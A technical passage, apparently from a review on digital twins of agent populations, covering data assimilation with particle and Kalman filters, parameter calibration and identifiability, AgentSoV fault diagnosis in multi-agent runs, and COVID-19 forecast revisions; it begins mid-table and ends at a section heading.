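| Weekly epidemic forecast | Yes | Yes | Through people | Depends on the definition |
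| Live model of agents nobody can act on | Yes | Yes | No | Digital shadow |

A replay cannot show what a change would have done, even though it can look more realistic than any simulation because every post in it is genuine. If a researcher deletes one post, the replies to it still appear at their recorded times. A replay is still useful as a benchmark for a model that can respond to changes, as in the airspace twin.

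The epidemic forecast meets the National Academies' conditions if health officials use it to open hospital beds or close schools and the next week's data reflect the results. Kritzinger and Karner would call it a shadow if the case data arrive automatically, and a model if staff enter them by hand. The broader definition is more helpful here because the officials need a forecast that arrives in time and is accurate enough to act on.

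In the last case, an outside research group might follow a site such as Moltbook through its public posts and use a model to forecast what its agents will do next. The group could adjust its data collection in response, which technically counts as a return flow. But if the forecasts don't change anyone's decisions, the model fails the condition about decisions. It could become part of a twin without any technical change if the site's owner began using it to make decisions.

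### From a machine to a population

An airline can install sensors on its engine, read the data and order repairs. In an agent ecosystem, different parties hold these powers. Users give the agents their instructions, AI companies run the language models, and the marketplace operator sees the orders. The National Academies list data ownership and liability among the unresolved barriers even for ordinary digital twins.

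A population also has no known equations that limit what its members can do, whereas the airspace twin can rely on energy equations that hold for every aircraft. Modellers of software agents can partly make up for this by running a copy of an agent's language model inside the simulation, which they could not do with a person. The copy would still lack the user's instructions and the agent's memory.

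Aircraft enter and leave the airspace all day, so turnover alone does not rule out a digital twin. But each flight has a filed plan and a known type, and the twin can draw on thousands of past flights of that type. An agent may arrive unannounced, look like an ordinary customer, and leave before anyone has enough data to model it individually. A modeller would probably have to group agents by type, as the airspace twin does, and estimate how many of each type are present.

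Finally, air traffic controllers act through agreed instructions, which pilots normally follow. The airspace twin includes eleven kinds, such as a new heading or altitude. A marketplace operator can change fees, limit how often agents place orders or suspend trading, but it cannot tell a user's agent to buy. Everyone involved with a flight also wants it to land safely, whereas sellers in a marketplace may welcome a price rise that buyers want the operator to prevent.

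### The case for a bounded twin

A twin could cover a single platform or one company's agents instead of the whole ecosystem, which would avoid much of this difficulty. Robinhood, for example, knows which accounts have agents and has detailed records. It can also intervene by choosing which companies' language models its in-app agents can use and by requiring customers to approve orders. It still lacks a full description of how the agents work, because other companies supply the models.

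Deciding which parts of the system to simulate is harder. The airspace twin simulates traffic in selected sectors and replays recorded flights everywhere else. A broker could similarly simulate its own customers' agents and replay recorded market prices. This would work on ordinary days, when the agents' trades hardly move the price, and could help the broker forecast order volumes or test a new approval rule. In a crash, the agents' sales would push the price down, but the replayed price would not react. The broker could add an estimate of that effect, but it would still not see other brokers' agents that run on the same language model and are selling at the same time.

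## Data assimilation in agent-based models

In the marketplace example, a survey lowered the estimated share of agents waiting to buy from 60% to 52%. In a single-equation model, an operator could make this correction by resetting one variable, but an agent-based model has no variable for the share. It has 10,000 simulated agents, 6,000 of them waiting. Before the run can continue, 800 of those have to start buying, but the survey doesn't show which ones. Researchers have worked on such problems for about ten years, mostly with simulated crowds and epidemics.

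### Why the weather methods do not transfer directly

The Kalman update moves an estimate part of the way towards an observation. This works for temperature, because every value between 14 °C and 15 °C is possible, but many attributes of a simulated person have no intermediate values. Suppose half the runs of a station model send a passenger to exit 2 and the other half send them to exit 8. The average is exit 5, which is wrong in every run. Averaging can fail even for positions. If the passenger walks past an information booth on the left in half the runs and on the right in the others, the average position is inside the booth.

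An agent's attributes also depend on one another. To change a simulated shopper from "has bought" to "waiting", a correction would have to refund the money, restock the seller and remove the purchase from the shopper's memory. Malleson, Minors and colleagues (2020) warn in *Simulating Crowds in Real Time with Agent-Based Modelling and a Particle Filter* that changing an agent's state from outside could make its behaviour nonsensical, because its rules rely on its goals and history.

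Matching observations to agents is another difficulty. A weather service knows where each thermometer is, so it knows which part of the simulated atmosphere to compare with the reading, but when a camera detects someone in a station hall, there is no way to tell from the detection which simulated passenger that is. Counting people instead of detecting individuals, as Wi-Fi sensors and many cameras do, avoids this problem, but many arrangements of individuals produce the same count.

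An early study by Ward, Evans and Malleson (2016) avoided most of these difficulties when it applied an ensemble Kalman filter to an agent-based model. Suchak, Kieu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Coupling an agent-based model and an ensemble Kalman filter* that the agents in that model hardly interacted. An equation for the whole population could have approximated the model's behaviour, so the study did not show whether the method works when agents get in each other's way.

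### A particle filter on a simulated crowd

The particle filter seems better suited to agents because it copies or drops whole runs without editing them, so every agent keeps a consistent history. Malleson and colleagues tested how large a crowd it can handle.

In their model, people with different top speeds enter a rectangular hall through three entrances on one side and walk to one of two exits on the other. When a fast walker catches up with a slow one, the fast walker steps to the left or right at random, which is the model's only source of chance. These encounters cause crowding.

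The researchers used an "identical twin" test, in which one run of the model stands in for reality. They added random errors to the positions in that run and gave the noisy positions to the filter as observations, which it used to correct other runs of the same model. Because they knew the true positions, they could measure the filter's error. They also made the task easier than it would be in a station by giving the filter each person's entry time, maximum walking speed and intended exit, and by specifying which simulated person each observation belonged to.

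With 1,000 runs, the filter reduced the error at every crowd size tested, from 2 people to 40. Ten runs were enough to place everyone accurately in a crowd of 10, but a crowd of 40 needed about 10,000 runs for similar accuracy. Malleson and colleagues conclude that the number of runs required grows exponentially with the number of agents.

If ten walkers each choose left or right, only about one run in a thousand will get all ten choices correct by chance. With twenty walkers, it is about one in a million. The filter keeps or drops each run as a whole, so it cannot combine a run that is correct about one walker with a run that is correct about another. The figures for 10 and 40 people imply that every ten extra people require roughly ten times as many runs. At that rate, a crowd of 100 would need about 10 billion runs, and the filter could not handle a marketplace of 10,000 agents.

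Too few runs lead to **particle deprivation**, in which almost all the runs that survive several corrections are copies of one or two ancestors. If the real crowd then does something that none of them simulates, the filter has no accurate run to select. The usual remedy is to shift every simulated person slightly at random so that the copies differ again. Malleson and colleagues chose the size of these shifts by trial and error. When they doubled it, the errors became substantially larger because the shifts pushed accurate runs off course.

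They suggest several ways to reduce the number of runs. One, which Wang and Hu proposed in 2015, selects parts of runs separately, so that a new run could take one walker from one run and the next walker from another. This avoids having to keep or discard each run whole, but it could put two walkers in the same spot, since walkers from different runs never had to avoid each other. Another, similar to localisation in weather models, divides the hall into regions and filters each one separately.

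### Real pedestrians at Grand Central

Random shifts restore variety in positions but not in destinations. This limitation mattered when Ternes, Ward and colleagues (2021), in *Data assimilation and agent-based modelling*, tested the particle filter on two minutes of camera footage of 274 people crossing the main concourse of Grand Central Terminal in New York, which is about 50 metres wide. The simulation had eleven gates and a round information booth in the middle. The filter used 5,000 runs and compared simulated with real positions every four seconds.

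| What the model knew about each person | Correction | Average error in position |
|---|---|---|
| Entrance, entry time, speed and exit | None | 7 m |
| Entrance and entry time | None | 13 m |
| Entrance and entry time | Standard particle filter | 17 m |
| Entrance and entry time | Adapted particle filter | 13 m |

The standard filter made the simulation worse than no correction. Simulated people walk almost straight to their exits, as did many of the real people, but some real people changed direction halfway across. In the first few seconds, the filter kept the runs whose exits matched the directions in which people set off. By the time someone turned towards a different exit, the filter had already discarded the runs in which that person was heading there.

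Ternes and colleagues then adapted the filter. A run that fits badly copies the positions from a better run but keeps its own exits and speeds, which preserves a variety of destinations. This undid the damage, but it was still no better than leaving the simulation uncorrected. The team suggests that future filters could let each person's exit change with a certain probability.

The test covered only two minutes of one fairly steady crowd, and both the filter and the model contributed to the error. Even when the model knew everyone's speed and exit, it was 7 metres off on average, because it has no rule for people who wander or change their minds. An identical-twin test cannot reveal this kind of structural error, since the same rules generate both the simulation and the "reality". Models of AI agents may well fail in the same way, because a user's instructions determine where an agent is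 heading, much as an exit does for a pedestrian, and the user can change them at any time.

### An ensemble Kalman filter in the same station

An ensemble Kalman filter can correct each person's position within a run, so it doesn't need a run that has everyone in the right place by chance. Suchak and colleagues tried one on a simulation of the same concourse with 20 people, using between 20 and 100 runs and correcting the positions every 20 time steps.

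The filter's corrected positions were often within about 7 cm of the true positions and usually more accurate than the observations. Without corrections, the errors were much larger. The filter used a hundred runs for 20 people, far fewer than the thousands that particle filters have used, although the studies differ too much for a direct comparison.

But this was another identical-twin test, and the simulated sensors had a typical error of only about 7 cm in each direction. Every run also started with the correct entrance and exit for every person, so the filter never had to average two destinations. Suchak and colleagues acknowledge both limits and cite work in other fields that found identical-twin tests overestimate how well assimilation works.

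In 2021, Clay and colleagues addressed the problem of unknown destinations with a variant called the reversible jump unscented Kalman filter. It jumps between discrete alternatives, such as two exits, instead of averaging them, which would be meaningless. However, they used a highly simplified environment, and Suchak and colleagues see no agreement yet on how best to handle destinations.

### Correcting totals and then the individuals

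Health agencies receive case counts by district during an epidemic rather than following individuals. *Score-Based Generative Data Assimilation for Integrating Aggregated Surveillance Data into Agent-Based Models* (Liang, Hauck et al., 2026) therefore presents a method, GenDA, that corrects the district totals first and then adjusts the simulated people. GenDA comes mainly from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the US.

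It was designed for epidemics, but the marketplace example shows how it works. Take three runs in place of the 100 that Liang and colleagues use, treat the marketplace as a single district, and suppose that half the agents are holding off when prices rise by 5%. One cycle has four steps:

1. **Forecast.** Each run has its own value of *b*, the agents' sensitivity to price. With values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, the runs forecast that 55%, 60% and 65% of agents will hold off.
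2. **Correct the totals.** A survey puts the share at 50%. The filter combines this with the forecasts and produces a corrected share for each run. Suppose these average 52%.
3. **Infer the parameter.** The runs' forecasts missed the corrected average by 3, 8 and 13 points. The smaller the miss, the more weight the run's value of *b* receives.
4. **Reassign individuals.** Suppose the corrected share for the second run is 52%. It has 6,000 agents waiting and should have 5,200, so the program picks 800 of them at random and switches them to buying. It leaves all their other attributes alone.

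The weight in step 3 is proportional to exp(−*d*² / 2*ν*²), where *d* is a run's miss and *ν* is the average miss, here 8 points. The three weights are about 0.93, 0.61 and 0.27, and the weighted average of *b* is 0.016. GenDA treats this weighted average as if it were a noisy measurement of *b*, and moves the runs' values, which average 0.02, part of the way towards it.

For step 2, GenDA uses the mathematics behind AI image generators. It describes how the forecast totals would gradually turn into random noise, then runs that process in reverse while pulling the result towards the observations. The method doesn't assume a bell curve or require training a neural network.

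#### Results against state-only correction

Liang and colleagues first tested GenDA on 4,000 simulated people on a grid, divided into 100 blocks. Each block had its own transmission rate and recovery rate, giving 200 unknown parameters. The true rates lay between 0.1 and 0.3, but the runs started from guesses centred on 0.4. The filter received counts of infected and resistant people in each block, with errors of about 10%. It corrected the simulation for 30 time steps, after which the simulation forecast without further data.

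Uncorrected runs soon diverged from the true epidemic. When the researchers corrected only the state and not the wrong rates, the simulation followed the epidemic closely for the first 30 steps, but its forecasts quickly got worse once the data stopped. GenDA also corrected the rates, and its forecasts of the overall totals stayed accurate up to step 100. Its forecasts for individual blocks got worse over time because chance encounters determine where infections end up.

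A second test used a map of part of Toronto, with about 6,000 people who moved between roughly 3,000 homes, schools, shops and other places. The filter received counts from only 100 randomly chosen locations. GenDA reproduced the main infection hotspots up to 30 steps after the data stopped, though with blurred edges. The hotspots faded when the filter corrected only the state. A simulation of an agent ecosystem that corrects its state but not its parameters could fail in the same way.

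The Toronto test used a real map but synthetic people, places, infections and case counts. The same model generated both the true epidemic and the forecasts, so GenDA had to find the right parameter values for rules that were already correct. Liang and colleagues did not run an ensemble Kalman filter that corrects the same rates, so their comparison shows the benefit of correcting parameters but not of the score-based filter itself.

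They also don't claim to recover what happened to individuals. Many combinations of infected people fit the same district totals, and step 4 picks one at random. They regard the inferred rates as summaries of what happens in a district, not as facts about the people in it. This is good enough for deciding which district needs more hospital beds, but not for tracing who infected whom. A marketplace operator could similarly use the method to forecast orders, but not to find the agent that started a crash.

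#### Totals from a real epidemic

In *Stochastic network epidemic model and particle filter*, Ul Haq and Richard (2026) applied a particle filter to real influenza case counts from Japanese prefectures between July 2024 and December 2025, and used it to forecast one week ahead. Their simulated people live on a grid and infect only their four neighbours. To avoid the exponential growth in runs, they compare only the total number of infected people with the data and estimate only the transmission rate.

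The method also guards against particle deprivation. At each correction, it drops the worst-fitting half of the runs and copies the best quarter unchanged. It replaces each run in the next-best quarter with two copies whose transmission rates differ slightly from the original. If too few of the surviving runs fit well, it alters the rates in all of them so that the estimate can follow a sudden change. A marketplace operator could use the same approach when agents' price sensitivity jumps. A run can match the total number of infections and still have them in the wrong places, so accurate totals are weak evidence that the simulated people behave realistically.

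### Agents that run on language models

Much of a language-model agent's state is text, including the user's instructions, the conversation so far and any notes the agent has stored from earlier sessions. The instructions "buy when the price falls below $40" and "wait for the end-of-month sale" have no average. Software can convert both into lists of numbers and average those, but the result generally doesn't correspond to any sensible instruction.

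Reassigning individuals, as GenDA does, is also harder with AI agents. In an epidemic model, "infected" is a label, and a person whose label changes behaves accordingly from the next step. When an AI agent is waiting, its text contains its reasons for waiting. If the program forces it to buy, those reasons are still there, and the agent may go back to waiting or even try to return the item.

A modeller could instead replace the waiting agent with a copy of one that is already buying, including its memory. Each agent would be consistent, as in a particle filter, but the program could replace agents one at a time. The copy would have to suit its new user, so this would probably work best among agents with similar tasks. Running many copies of a large population of language-model agents would also be expensive.

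#### Kalman filtering on records of agent teams

Another approach is to describe the text with a few numbers and track those. *AgentSoV* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) does this to find which step caused a failure when AI agents carry out a task. The method comes from factories, where a part misaligned at one station can cause defects at every later station.

AgentSoV divides the record of a run into stages, such as looking up information, reasoning and giving the final answer. Two equations describe each stage *k*:

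*x*ₖ = *F* · *x*ₖ₋₁ + *B* · *u*ₖ + *H* · *z*ₖ + noise

*y*ₖ = *C* · *x*ₖ + noise

The diagnostic state *x*ₖ is a short list of numbers that summarises how the run is going. *F* determines how much of the previous stage's state carries over, *u*ₖ is the information that enters the stage, and *z*ₖ is a fault that arises there. *B* and *H* determine how *u*ₖ and *z*ₖ, respectively, change the state. The measurements *y*ₖ come from the record, and *C* determines which parts of the state they reveal.

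The numbers represent different things in different systems. For agents that call software tools, the state has four components, which cover things such as failed calls and unresolved errors. For agents that mostly exchange messages, a language encoder converts each message into a long list of numbers, which the researchers compress to 16.

AgentSoV fits its equations to runs without faults. It uses Kalman filtering to estimate the state during fitting if the state is hidden, but ordinary regression is enough when the compressed messages serve as the state. To diagnose a failed run, it predicts how the run should have gone and searches for the fault that best explains the differences between the predicted and actual runs at the stage where it occurred and all later stages.

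In 103 failed runs of a tool-using agent, AgentSoV identified the faulty step 37.5% of the time. GPT-5.5, which is no longer OpenAI's strongest model, reached 16.5% with the best of three prompting methods, and random guessing reached 11.7%. Without the carry-over between stages, AgentSoV's accuracy fell to 27.6%, so the way errors spread helps identify the faulty step. On 54 failed runs of Magentic-One, a team of agents that browses the web and writes code, AgentSoV scored 39.3% and GPT-5.5 31.5%.

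AgentSoV can also identify the stages most worth observing. For Magentic-One, observing 10% of the stages gave the same accuracy as observing all of them, whereas the tool-using agent needed broader coverage. An operator who cannot record everything could use a similar calculation to decide what to log.

AgentSoV is still far from data assimilation for an agent ecosystem. It analyses completed runs, so it has no live simulation to correct, and it does not forecast what a population of agents will do next. The tested systems are small and work on one task at a time. In the largest set of runs, five agents make ten calls to a language model in a known order. Marketplace agents have different owners, join and leave freely, and often influence each other only through prices, so no single log records how an error passes from one to another.

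There is also no known way to reverse the compression and turn 16 corrected numbers back into the instructions and memory of a working agent. GenDA, by contrast, can restart its simulation after each correction because it has a method for turning a corrected total back into individual people.

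## Calibrating parameters and the limits of what data can identify

Correcting a running simulation works only for a while if its parameters are wrong. In the tests of GenDA, simulations that kept incorrect infection rates became inaccurate soon after the data stopped. A modeller can read some parameters, such as the fee a marketplace charges, from records. The modeller has to estimate others, such as agents' sensitivity to price, by comparing simulations with data, and sometimes several values fit the data equally well.

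### Fitting without a likelihood

Statisticians usually fit a model using its likelihood, the probability that the model would produce the observed data given certain parameter values. For most agent-based models, nobody can calculate the likelihood. In a realistic marketplace, where agents differ and remember past prices, the operator would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of individual choices that leads to the observed totals. Running the simulation is much easier, so modellers compare its output with the data instead.

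The **method of simulated moments** compares summary numbers, called moments, such as the average number of orders per hour and how much it varies. The modeller searches for the parameters *θ* that minimise

*f*(*θ*) = (*g* − *ĝ*(*θ*))ᵀ **W** (*g* − *ĝ*(*θ*))

where *g* holds the moments of the real data, *ĝ*(*θ*) holds the same moments averaged over several simulations, and **W** sets how much each one counts. The method needs only a simulator and a list of moments, but the list is arbitrary, and very different histories can share the same averages. It also returns a single estimate, with no indication of how many others fit nearly as well.

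**Approximate Bayesian computation** starts from a prior, a probability distribution over parameter values before seeing the data. It draws sets of values from the prior, runs the simulation with each set, and keeps those whose output falls within a chosen tolerance of the data. The sets it keeps approximate the posterior, the probability distribution over parameter values given the data. A strict tolerance excludes poor fits but rejects nearly every run. Malleson and colleagues note that methods of this kind often need a million runs, and describe a way to reduce that number by ruling out implausible values first.

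**Neural posterior estimation** uses simulation runs to train a neural network to infer which parameter values probably produced a given output. Given the real data, the trained network returns a posterior without further runs. The real system has to resemble the training simulations. Zhang, Li and Tang (2026) warn in *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models* that a trained network can become inaccurate when the system changes, and their remedy requires new simulations of the changed system. After an overnight model swap, the marketplace operator would have to find out the new rules and put them in the simulator before running those simulations.

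A **surrogate** is a fast model fitted to imitate a slower one. Here it predicts how badly a given set of parameters will fit. A search that relies on the surrogate alone can settle on values that look good only because the surrogate is wrong. Habtemariam and Lee (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted calibration of Agent-based Models*, therefore used the surrogate to rank the candidates and ran the full simulation on the top-ranked half. They tried 48 set-ups on two economic models. Surrogates usually saved significant time, but on average they did not make the estimates significantly more accurate, and the best set-up differed between the two models.

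**Differentiable simulators** calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the misfit, so the search can move directly towards a better fit instead of trying values. *Large Population Models* (Chopra, 2025) reports that this cut the time to calibrate a model of New York's 8.4 million people from 100,000 hours to 20 minutes. The same comparison gives the speed-up as 3,000 times, but those two durations imply 300,000. The method needs a usable derivative for every rule, which an agent that calls a vendor's language model over the internet does not provide. The search also finds only one good fit, and Chopra acknowledges that several sets of parameters may match the same data.

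### How well the methods recover known parameters

Researchers compare calibration methods with identical-twin tests, in which they know the true parameters. *A Comparison of Economic Agent-Based Model Calibration Methods* (Platt, 2019) used these tests to compare simulated moments, two other methods that minimise a distance between real and simulated data, and a Bayesian method that estimates the likelihood from the spread of simulated values. The Bayesian method did best in nearly every test. In a model with five unknown parameters, its total error was 0.17, compared with at least 0.65 for the others.

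One of Platt's tests is particularly relevant to agents whose model changes overnight. It used a random walk whose typical step size doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 partway through. The method of simulated moments estimated both values as 1, the highest value allowed. Platt attributes this error to averaging the moments over the whole series, which mixes the periods before and after the change.

Platt then applied the Bayesian method to a model of the UK housing market with about 100 parameters. The method recovered four unknown parameters reasonably well, but when 19 were unknown, it recovered only 11. Five of the other eight were off by more than 35% of the range searched. Platt used only one of the model's output series and expects that using more would help.

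Neural methods have since produced more accurate estimates than this Bayesian method with far fewer simulation runs. *Black-box Bayesian inference for economic agent-based models* (Dyer, Cannon and colleagues, 2022) tested both on models simple enough to calculate the correct posterior. On a model of asset traders, the neural methods came closer to that posterior with 10,000 runs than the older method did with 150,000, provided the network learned its own summaries of the data. With hand-picked summaries, they had no clear advantage in one of two tests. On a model of three related prices, the neural methods did better with 1,000 runs than the older method did with a million. *Simulation-Efficient Double-Flow Neural Posterior Estimation for Agent-Based Models* (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026) cut the number of runs for the trader model by another 90% by using a second network to generate extra training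 examples.

In one of Dyer and colleagues' tests, however, even the correct posterior was spread widely over two of the four parameters, because the data contained too little information to narrow it. A perfect method would have reproduced that spread.

### Structural and practical identifiability

A model is **structurally identifiable** if perfect data, unlimited and free of noise, would single out one set of parameter values. It is **practically identifiable** if the limited, noisy data that the modeller really has would do so. *Variational autoencoder for inference of nonlinear mixed effect models* (2026) expresses the general requirement as a rule that different parameter values must give different probability distributions of the data:

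*p*(*y* | *θ*₁) = *p*(*y* | *θ*₂) for every possible *y* only if *θ*₁ = *θ*₂

Whether data can identify a parameter depends on what *y* contains and on what happened while the modeller was collecting it. In the marketplace of 10,000 agents, even perfect data cannot identify the price sensitivity *b* while prices are flat. If prices rose once by 0.1%, perfect data would identify *b*, but real data might not. With *b* at 0.02, the rise would make 20 more agents hold off, while chance alone typically changes the number holding off by about 46 in a single round.

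#### Two perfect fits

Now suppose the operator logs only the total number of orders, which comes to 1,200 an hour, or 0.12 per agent. Some of the agents are actively looking for something to buy and the rest are idle. Orders per agent-hour therefore equal the active share times the orders per active agent:

0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12

0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12

The log fits perfectly if 40% of agents are active and each places 0.3 orders an hour, or if 60% are active and each places 0.2. Any other pair of values whose product is 0.12 fits equally well, so the operator would see no difference if one value doubled and the other halved. *LLM-IDEA* (2026), which describes an AI agent that designs experiments to tell models apart, calls this kind of trade-off a symmetry between parameters and output.

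The operator then considers a cap of 0.25 orders an hour per active agent, or one order every four hours. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume all active agents order at the same rate.

| Version | Orders per hour now | Orders per hour with the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 40% active, 0.3 orders each | 1,200 | 4,000 × 0.25 = 1,000 |
| 60% active, 0.2 orders each | 1,200 | 6,000 × 0.2 = 1,200 |

The cap either removes a sixth of all orders or has no effect. The operator can't tell which from past orders, no matter how many years of them it has or how well the simulation fits them.

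Real agent-based models have many more parameters that could offset one another in this way. *Bias and Identifiability in the Bounded Confidence Model* (2025) found identifiability problems even in a very simple model of how opinions spread and warns that more complex models are likely to have them too.

### Good fits with wrong incentives

Hong, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemic Forecasting and Behavioral Response Estimation with a Behavior-Coupled SEIR Model*, provide a clear example with human behaviour. In their model, a share *x* of the population follows social distancing rules, which reduces transmission to (1 − *x*) times its normal rate. This share changes over time:

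d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) · *G*

*G* is the current advantage of complying over not complying. It is a weighted average of four "payoff gaps". Each gap is the advantage in one of four cases, where either nobody or 5% of people are infected, and either everyone else or nobody else complies. The researchers tried to infer the four gaps from the infection curve alone.

They first used synthetic epidemics, so they knew the true gaps. For each of the model's six behavioural regimes, they fitted 60 days of data 200 times, varying the assumed properties of the disease by up to 20%.

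| Course of the epidemic | When infections are high, complying pays | Median misfit | Median total error in the four gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peak | Never | 0.00059 | 3.64 |
| One peak | Only if enough others comply | 0.00058 | 3.04 |
| Fading waves | Only if few enough others comply | 0.00056 | 0.01 |
| Fading waves | Always | 0.00057 | 0.03 |
| Waves that grow at first | Always | 0.00057 | 0.11 |
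| Borderline between fading and growing | Always | 0.00057 | 0.10 |

The fits are equally good in all six regimes, so the misfit doesn't show that the estimates in the top two rows are nearly useless. The absolute values of the true gaps in those rows add up to only about 4 to 4.5.

Hong and colleagues do not explain the difference, but their equation suggests a reason. In the two regimes with one peak, people do worse by complying than by not complying when few others comply, so compliance collapses. Once *x* is close to zero, the factor *x*(1 − *x*) is too, and *G* has little effect. If 1% of people comply, transmission is at 99% of its normal rate, and no change in the gaps could raise it by more than the remaining 1%. The infection curve therefore contains information about incentives only in the short period before compliance disappears. In the other regimes, rising infections bring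 compliance back, and each wave provides more information about the gaps.

Forecasts were precise and accurate in the two regimes with the worst estimates, because the gaps no longer affected the epidemic. In the bottom two rows of the table, the estimates were good but the median forecast could miss the peaks, because a small error near the border between regimes can turn fading waves into growing ones.

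The poor estimates would matter if a government wanted to pay people to comply. Suppose the payment is worth 2 on the model's scale. When infections are high and nobody else complies, the true gap is −1.4 in the first row of the table and −2.4 in the second, so the payment would make complying worthwhile in the first but not in the second. The estimates are off by an average of 0.8 to 0.9 per gap, so a government relying on them could easily make the wrong decision.

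#### Forecasts for four US states

The researchers then fitted the model to hospital data from the first year of COVID-19. They estimated infections by assuming that 7% of infected people enter hospital about nine days later. For comparison, they ran the same model without a behavioural response. The errors below are in infected people per 10,000 residents, for forecasts made after 120 days of data.

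| State | Error over 60 days, with and without behaviour | Error over 90 days, with and without behaviour | Waves inferred from 90, 120 and 150 days of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 9.8 and 14.8 | 12.2 and 24.4 | Growing, fading, fading |
| Arizona | 5.1 and 11.6 | 15.6 and 26.7 | Growing, fading, fading |
| California | 3.9 and 7.5 | 11.2 and 16.3 | One peak, fading, fading |
| Colorado | 2.7 and 2.8 | 4.3 and 4.0 | Fading, fading, fading |

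Including behaviour reduced the error by 31% to 56% in three states but made little difference in Colorado, where the seasons alone produced a second wave in the model. In California, the forecasts followed infections for two to three months and then missed the timing and size of the winter peak.

The inferred incentives were much less stable than the forecasts. The Texas forecasts made after 120 and 150 days both captured the size of the next wave. But the 120-day fit implied that people are better off complying only if few enough others do, while the 150-day fit implied that they are always better off complying. Hong and colleagues link such shifts to the changing mix of restrictions in the data. People's incentives may really have changed, but with hospital data alone, several sets of incentives might also fit about equally well.

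Colorado's estimated gaps were around 100 times as large as those of the other states, and they shrank by two-thirds between the 90-day and 150-day fits. The researchers interpret large gaps as fast adaptation. But if people already respond almost immediately, an even faster response would hardly change the infection curve, so the size of the gaps may be impossible to determine from the data either.

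### What can narrow the range

**More kinds of data** help if they separate the parameters that offset each other. If the marketplace also logged how many agents had searched for an item in the past hour, it could estimate the active share directly, and the order total would then give the rate. Daily or weekly order totals would add nothing, because they depend on the same product of active share and rate. *Multi-objective Bayesian inference in an agent-based model of zebrafish patterns* (2026) found that the final stripe pattern of normal fish was not enough to identify two parameters of cell growth. Combining four well-chosen measures of fit identified both, as did combining eighty.

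The gain also depends on timing. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan (2024), in *Parameter estimation in behavioral epidemic models with endogenous societal risk-response*, generated 100 synthetic epidemics and fitted the same model to them. With 60 days of deaths, they could estimate how infectious the disease was but not how strongly or quickly people reacted to it, because most of the reaction had not happened yet. Adding data on people's contacts reduced the error of the following year's forecast by only 8%. Compared with the error from 60 days of deaths alone, the error with 120 days of data was 79% lower with contact data and 36% lower without it. With a full year of data, deaths alone did just as well.

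Operators can run experiments to create conditions that are missing from past data. The operator could apply the cap to 1,000 randomly chosen agents for ten hours. The 40% version predicts 1,000 orders from them and the 60% version 1,200, and chance would typically shift the total by only about 35. The experiment has to use a cap for which the two versions make different predictions. A cap of 0.35 would affect neither version, so it couldn't help the operator choose between them. A small trial can also mislead if agents influence one another. Capping every agent might lower prices and attract new buyers, but capping a tenth of them would not. Experiments also can't show how agents behave in a crash, because no operator would cause one on purpose.

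**Informative priors** add knowledge from outside the data. If earlier surveys suggest that 55% to 65% of agents are active, the 60% version becomes much more likely. *Reliability, Embeddedness, and Agency* (2025), a model of how people adopt AI agents, recommends mild priors when the data cover only part of the adoption curve. But order totals can never correct a mistaken prior about the active share, because they are equally probable under both versions. The resulting narrow posterior would reflect the survey, not the orders, and the operator should say so when reporting it.

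**Forecasting with every parameter set that fits** shows how much the problem matters for a given decision. If the operator knows only that between 30% and 70% of agents are active, the cap could leave from 750 to 1,200 orders an hour. That is enough to conclude that a payment system built for 1,300 can handle the load, but not to promise sellers that the cap won't reduce their sales. The range is calculated from the model's rules, so it would be too narrow if those rules were wrong.

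A search for the best fit stops once it finds one, so finding other parameter values that fit as well takes deliberate effort. A simple check is to repeat the search from different starting points or with different algorithms. In Platt's random walk test, two algorithms used the same measure of fit, but one estimated the two step sizes as 0.14 and 0.29 and the other as 0.62 and 0.79, which suggests that many values fitted about equally well. Agreement between searches is weaker evidence, because both algorithms gave the same wrong answer of 1 and 1 when they used simulated moments.

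### When short forecasts can ignore the problem

If nothing changes, both versions of the marketplace predict 1,200 orders for the next hour, so the operator can plan its servers without knowing how many agents are active. The same applies whenever the forecast is about the quantity the model was fitted to and conditions stay within the range the data cover.

When data are scarce, leaving out parameters that the data can't identify may improve a forecast. With 60 days of data on deaths, Osi and Ghaffarzadegan got an 11% smaller error from a model that ignored behaviour than from the correct model. With 120 days of data, however, the simpler model could not produce a second wave, so its error was 93% above the correct model's original level.

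Changes in conditions are what matter, and they can happen even over a short horizon. If the operator introduces the cap at noon, the forecast for one o'clock already depends on the active share. The same is true if a vendor limits how often its agents can place orders, even if the operator changes nothing. Forecasts of turning points are also vulnerable, as the missed peaks in the synthetic epidemics show.

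### Why recalibrating more often does not help

An operator who recalibrates every hour will have 720 fits after a month. Each fit uses a new order total, so together they estimate the product, 0.12, very precisely. They cannot determine the active share, because every order total depends on it only through that product.

Frequent fits can also create the appearance of change. One hour's search might end at 40% active and the next hour's at 60% only because the searches started from different values. An operator who plots these estimates would see agents becoming active and going idle when their behaviour had not changed.

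A particle filter can make the opposite mistake because of particle deprivation. Its runs start with many different active shares that all fit equally well, but after enough corrections nearly all the surviving runs may have the same share by chance. The operator would then see an estimate that looks more certain than it should.

New data help when they come from new conditions. Osi and Ghaffarzadegan's estimates improved after the first wave because people had reacted to the deaths, and a price jump after months of flat prices would reveal the marketplace's *b*. An operator gains more from recalibrating once after such an event than from recalibrating hundreds of times on data from ordinary hours.

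## COVID-19 forecasts and the changes in behaviour they missed

The COVID-19 pandemic was the largest test so far of forecasts that modellers kept recalibrating while people reacted to the epidemic. Alessandro Vespignani, an epidemic modeller at Northeastern University, contrasts epidemics with the weather: "If we all open an umbrella, it will rain anyway" (Northeastern University, 2025). An epidemic, however, spreads differently when people avoid crowded places.

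On 26 March 2020, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME) projected about 81,000 US deaths through August, with a range of 38,000 to 162,000. By 20 May, its projection had risen to 143,357, with a range of 115,378 to 207,364. IHME's *Why our COVID-19 total death projections for the United States* (2020) attributes the increase mainly to the earlier assumption that all states would keep strict distancing until at least the end of May. Many states lifted their rules sooner, and people began to move around more. IHME also changed its method on 4 May, replacing a curve fitted to past deaths with a hybrid that includes a model of transmission, so the assumption may not account for the whole increase.

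Recalibrating the March model more often would not have solved this problem. The modellers had to guess how much people would distance in future, and past deaths contained little information about when states would reopen. Deaths also follow infections by weeks, so the effects of reopening appeared late in the data.

### Scoring millions of case forecasts

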